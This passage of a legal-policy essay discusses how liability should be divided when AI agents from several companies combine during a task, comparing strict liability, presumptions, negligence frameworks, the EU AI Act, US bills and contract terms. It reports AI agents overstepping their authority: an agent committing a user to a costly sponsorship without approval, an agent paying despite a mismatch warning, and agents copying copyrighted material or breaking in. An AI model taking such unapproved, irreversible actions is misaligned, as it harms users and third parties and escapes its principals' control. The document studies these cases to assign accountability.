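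The group therefore considered strict liability. In one version, a defined set of companies, such as the model developer, the assistant's seller and the business deploying it, would share liability from the start. A victim could claim from any of them, and the companies would then divide the liability in contribution proceedings, based partly on how much each controlled. Disputes over technical evidence could make those proceedings slow, so the law could instead name one company to pay first and let it seek contributions afterwards. The group suggested choosing this company by its ability to pay or its proximity, and expected the choice to be difficult.

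A rule that names one company as the first payer for all victims will be inconvenient for either customers or outsiders. Customers can most easily find the company that took on the task, but outsiders such as the cloud provider may know only which agent broke in.

### Moral hazard and hops

Members who favoured strict liability wanted to spare victims from arguing over who was at fault. Others worried that this liability would have no clear limits. The law has mostly applied strict liability to dangerous activities and defective products, where the scope of the risk is fairly clear, but harm from an agent may spread in unexpected directions. Some firms might stay out of the market to avoid that risk.

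The critics also raised moral hazard. Users who never pay for harm may use agents carelessly, and a company that invested in testing would be liable on the same terms as one that didn't. The testing objection seems weak if a company pays for the harm its own agent causes, because preventing harm through testing still saves it money. The objection is stronger if several companies share the bill according to their control. A company with a lot of control would then owe a large share however careful it had been, and much of the savings from its care would go to the others. Some members instead replied that even a careful company chose to release a product it knew was unpredictable.

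As a compromise, lawmakers could apply strict liability only to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers. They could also limit the losses a company has to cover, either by capping the amount or by distance ("one-hop, two-hop"), though the paper doesn't define a hop. If hops are counted from the agent to its victims, the cloud provider is one hop away and the strangers whose documents leaked are two hops away. A one-hop limit would then exclude the strangers, who could do almost nothing to protect themselves.

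A rule could also count hops from one company to the next. With a one-hop limit, a company would be liable for an agent that its own agent engaged, but not for the next agent down the chain. It could then escape liability by placing another company's agent between itself and the risky step. A monetary cap on liability would be cruder but harder to evade.

### Agents that combine at run time

Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, argues that rules designed for a single agent fail when agents from several companies combine during a task. In Srinivasan's example, Company X's agent hands work to Company Y's agent, which calls Company Z's. No human chose that combination, and a business using X's agent may not know that Z took part.

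Several legal doctrines are hard to apply here. An employer is liable for an employee whose work it authorised, but nobody at X authorised anything that Z's agent did. Product law on components assumes that the manufacturer selected the parts in advance. Courts could treat the three companies as joint wrongdoers, but they would need to know what each agent contributed, and most systems don't record what passes between agents.

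The missing records are the more serious problem, because no statute can recreate a message that nobody kept. Lawmakers can at least write a rule for partners that a company didn't choose, as American law did when it made a railroad answer for a steamship line with which it had no joint arrangement. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff and a verifiable identity for every agent, because even a perfect log is of little use if nobody can tell which company built the agent it describes.

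Srinivasan lists three options for assigning liability without choosing among them: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility.

To compare the options, suppose a customer asks X's orchestrator to pay a $9,000 invoice. Y's agent misreads the account number. Z's agent then sends the money despite a warning that the name and number don't match, and the money can't be recovered. Suppose also that a court with all the evidence would assign 10% of the fault to X, for letting its orchestrator use an agent it knew little about, 50% to Y and 40% to Z.

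| Option | If all three can pay | If Y is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, with recourse by fault | The customer collects $9,000 from any of them; X finally bears $900, Y $4,500 and Z $3,600 | The customer still collects $9,000; X bears $1,800 and Z $7,200 if they split Y's part by fault |
| Shares by fault, each company owing only its own | X pays $900, Y $4,500 and Z $3,600 | The customer collects $4,500 and loses $4,500 |
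| Presumption against X, which X cannot rebut | X pays $9,000 and probably lacks the evidence to recover any of it | The same |
| Presumption against X, which X rebuts | The customer must claim from Y and Z under some other rule | The same, but only Z can pay |

As the last row shows, lawmakers who adopt a presumption would still have to decide what happens once X has produced its evidence. They would also have to say whether "primary responsibility" means the whole loss, as the table assumes, or only the largest share.

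*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, recommends joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users of generative AI. Otherwise, victims could receive less money when jurors shift blame from the system to its user, because users may be unable to pay. The study also concludes that jurors are unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company that deployed an AI system, contrary to the common objection that joint and several liability leads jurors to find a rich company slightly at fault so that the victim gets paid. Nevada and Oregon provide a partial precedent, because they keep joint and several liability for some environmental harms but generally limit each negligent defendant to its own share of the damages.

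### The presumption against the orchestrator's developer

Srinivasan mentions the presumption only briefly, but it is the closest of the three options to an orchestrator rule. The argument for it is that X's software chose the other agent and X's agent could see the whole task. An annex to IMDA's paper lists mistakes that a company providing orchestration can make, such as routing a task to the wrong tool, carrying on after a critical failure without alerting anyone, or giving an agent more access than intended. X also knows what the customer asked for, so it could compare the final payment with the original invoice, while Y and Z may have seen only their own parts of the job.

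The case against the presumption is that X can't inspect its rivals' models. X may not know how often Y's agent misreads an invoice, and after a loss it would need Y's and Z's records to rebut the presumption. If orchestrators cause as small a share of failures as they did in the failure-attribution tests, the presumption would also initially place fault on the wrong company in most cases.

X might respond by refusing to use outside agents. Whether that is bad depends on what X knows about them. Suppose X's own invoice reader causes an average loss of $50 per job, while half of the outside readers cause an average loss of $20 and the other half $100. If X has to cover the loss and can tell the outside readers apart, it hires one of the safer ones, as it should. If it can't tell them apart, it expects a loss of $60 from an outside reader and uses its own. Customers then miss out on the safer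 specialists, and large companies with an agent for every task gain an advantage over small ones.

The presumption would therefore work better alongside published error rates or a warranty that X could enforce against the outside company. Under the presumption, X would have a reason to pay attention to them, which it lacks if its customers bear the loss.

Srinivasan's presumption could target either the provider of orchestration software or its operator, which may be different companies. In IMDA's annex, the provider designs how tasks get routed, while the operator sets permissions and thresholds, monitors each run and can stop it. A provider that publishes a free orchestration framework may never learn who uses it, while the operator decides whether a $9,000 payment needs approval. If the aim is to get somebody to check payments, the presumption should usually fall on the operator. The provider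 is the better target when the routing software is faulty.

### Other frameworks applied to the same chain

Gabison and Xian treat a chain as a series of principals and agents. A person who carelessly chooses someone to do a job can be liable for negligent selection, and one who fails to supervise the work can be liable for negligent supervision. Gabison and Xian apply negligent selection to the human's choice of the original agent. When that agent chooses other agents, they think negligent supervision fits better. The law expects more supervision when the stakes are higher, so an agent that orders building materials for a library needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

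In the invoice case, X would be liable if it supervised its orchestrator too loosely for payments of this size. Y and Z would be liable for their own agents. If the court couldn't separate the causes, the customer could collect everything from any of the three, and their contracts would determine who finally paid. Existing law would probably handle the case in much the same way, which is both a strength and a limitation of the proposal. Gabison and Xian also had fairly small systems in mind. They expected systems of a hundred or more agents to stay mostly in research for some time, which already looks doubtful after the break-in at Hugging Face.

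In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao asks where the agent's actions departed from what the user authorised. In one of Yao's cases, taken from a New York Times report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay that, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

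Yao proposes that courts check the log for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to the user's goal. The sponsorship passes that test because it was a way of getting to Davos. Heyneman had never approved it, so he resembles a client who tells a contractor what to achieve and leaves the method to the contractor. Liability would shift to the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without asking. If no such chain exists because the agent took up a goal of its own, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to spend money could still bear part of the fault.

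The invoice payment also served the customer's goal, so the customer should not bear the loss. It is harder to say which company should. Yao's standard of care requires an agent to get confirmation before any irreversible or financially important act, and Z's agent sent the money. But only X has contact with the customer. To comply, Z's agent would have to send a question back through Y's agent to X's, and each company would have to build its agent to pass such questions on. The framework works well for dividing fault between a user and a developer, but much less well for dividing it among companies.

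Yao's rule for missing records would be easier to apply to the chain. If a log is incomplete or self-serving, the party that controlled the logging would have to prove its case. Each company in the chain could carry that burden for the messages its own agent received and sent. Yao admits that evidence from delegation chains will be more complicated than a single agent's logs.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts draw a graph of everyone involved. The people, companies and AI agents are its nodes, and arrows between them show who designed, instructed or deployed whom. Each arrow gets a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, which depends on three features of the AI system:

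- the goals it pursued, as evidence of intent
- what it could predict, as evidence of foresight
- its safeguards, as evidence of care

The court uses the agents' nodes to trace fault back to people and companies.

In the main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates agents called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Suppose the developer built CreatorBot to gather data as fast as possible, and CreatorBot's log shows that it noted a high probability of infringement and went ahead. The developer's arrow is then heavy and the user's is light. If the user had also told CreatorBot to get around a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows would be heavy.

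In the invoice case, this method gives Z a heavy arrow because its agent saw a warning and paid anyway. The weight of Y's arrow would depend on whether Y's own tests had shown that its agent often misread invoices. X's arrow would be light unless X had let its orchestrator engage any agent it found. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but in practice it would still divide the loss by fault. Mukherjee and Chang provide no formula for turning these weights into percentages of the $9,000, and they leave causation and damages to other rules.

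The method could lead companies to prefer agents that detect fewer risks, because an agent that records the risks it detects creates evidence against its operator. Courts could counter this by treating poor monitoring as a missing safeguard.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes treating a collective of agents as a firm. The customer would then claim $9,000 from the collective without showing which agent went wrong. But a collective that formed for a few seconds has no bank account to pay from. The paper separately suggests that markets for agents could require agents to have insurance before entering, with higher premiums for riskier agents. An insurer could then pay the customer's claim.

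If X, Y and Z contributed equally to the insurance, each would pay $3,000 on average and have the same weak incentives as under an equal split. Premiums based on each company's record would give them better incentives. Company law normally protects a firm's owners from its debts, so if the collective were treated like a firm and had no insurance or assets, the customer could be worse off than with a simple claim against X.

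Some proposals would classify agents before dividing any loss. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a framework by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain that classifies AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. The framework borrows from medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves. X, Y and Z are all identifiable owners, so it would keep them responsible, but it doesn't say which of them should pay. It is more useful when there is no identifiable owner in Z's place.

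### What enacted law settles

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. Srinivasan objects that it doesn't specify which of several companies loses this defence, but the natural reading is that X, Y and Z all do. However, the statute doesn't rank them, so the ordinary law of negligence and comparative fault determines how fault is divided among them.

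The European Union's AI Act divides companies into providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Alice would be neither, because the Act excludes purely personal use. Providers of high-risk systems have heavier duties than deployers, including risk management. *AUDITA* (2026) notes that high-risk systems must also record events so that others can trace and audit what happened.

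Under Article 25 of the Act, which covers the value chain, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one, takes over the provider's duties. The provider of such a system must also agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. That suits a company that chooses its suppliers in advance, but it is hard to see how X could sign such an agreement with Z, which its agent had never encountered before. An agent that pays invoices also probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

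Regulators enforce these duties, mainly with fines. The Act doesn't say how companies should divide a victim's damages. A breach might help prove carelessness under national law, but the European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made such claims easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for legislation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers defective software but not a lost payment.

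In the United States, several federal proposals focus on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This liability would give victims a defendant who can usually pay. It would also address what Rossini (2026, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*) considers the most serious gap, the liability of model developers.

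A rule of this kind wouldn't settle the invoice case by itself. If the three agents ran on models from three developers, the customer would presumably have to show whose model had misbehaved. A court would also have to decide whether Z's payment was unintended, since Z's agent sent the money where Y's agent had told it to. If the developers paid for all the harm, X, Y and Z would have less reason to set sensible permissions, which the developers don't control.

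A draft Senate bill could also override California's AB 316, depending on the bill's wording. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws.

### How contracts can undo a default

Companies can often replace a default rule with their own terms. In IMDA's hypothetical, the assistant's terms of use include a warning that it may take unexpected actions and a clause making Alice responsible for whatever it does. If every company in a chain writes similar terms for the next one, the loss falls on whoever can't pass it on, usually the user. The group worried about this result and asked whether the law should stop a company from disclaiming liability for a harm merely by warning that it might happen.

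The presumption against X would give it a good reason to keep records and check payments, because X would have to pay the customer $9,000 whenever it couldn't show who made the mistake. That reason mostly disappears if X's terms of use make customers bear the cost of wrong payments and courts enforce those terms. X might still worry about its reputation, but the presumption would have no effect in the cases lawmakers designed it for.

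Contracts between the companies change who finally pays without reducing what the customer can collect. Suppose Z is a large payment company and Y is a start-up with $2,000 in assets. Z agrees to work with Y's agent only if Y covers any damages that Z has to pay. The customer collects $9,000 from Z, Z recovers $2,000 from Y, and Y goes bankrupt. Y can't lose more than it has, so promising to cover more than $2,000 gives it no extra reason to be careful. If Y could pay in full, Z would have no financial reason to heed the warning about the account.

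This may not apply between companies of similar size that know each other's agents. They can use contracts to assign the checking to whichever company can do it most cheaply, as the Coase theorem predicts. Problems arise when one side writes standard terms and the other side accepts them without reading them or has an agent accept them.

An outsider is in a better legal position than Alice because a contract generally binds only those who made it, and the cloud provider never agreed to the assistant's terms of use. But IMDA's group thought a disclaimer might still influence whether a court finds a duty of care, or how far that duty extends.

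Some laws already limit disclaimers, such as Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and its consumer protection statute. Courts may also refuse to let a general warning excuse a company. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's arguments that users could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. That case concerned published statements, not payments, but the same argument is even weaker for a company that sells an agent to save people the trouble of checking.

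Lawmakers who want a default rule to change how companies behave would therefore have to stop companies from waiving it in their contracts with consumers. They could still let businesses agree on other terms with each other. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods throughout the week but whose staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within that week.

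Without such a clause, a company may be bound by deals its software makes by mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about automated currency trading, a cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update some security credentials. As a result, a trader's program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The court held that the trades were binding because the trader's programmer had not known of any mistake when writing the program. One judge disagreed and would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the trades as an error. The programs in that case followed fixed rules, and it is unclear whether courts would also apply the test of the programmer's knowledge to an AI agent, which may make a deal its programmer never considered.
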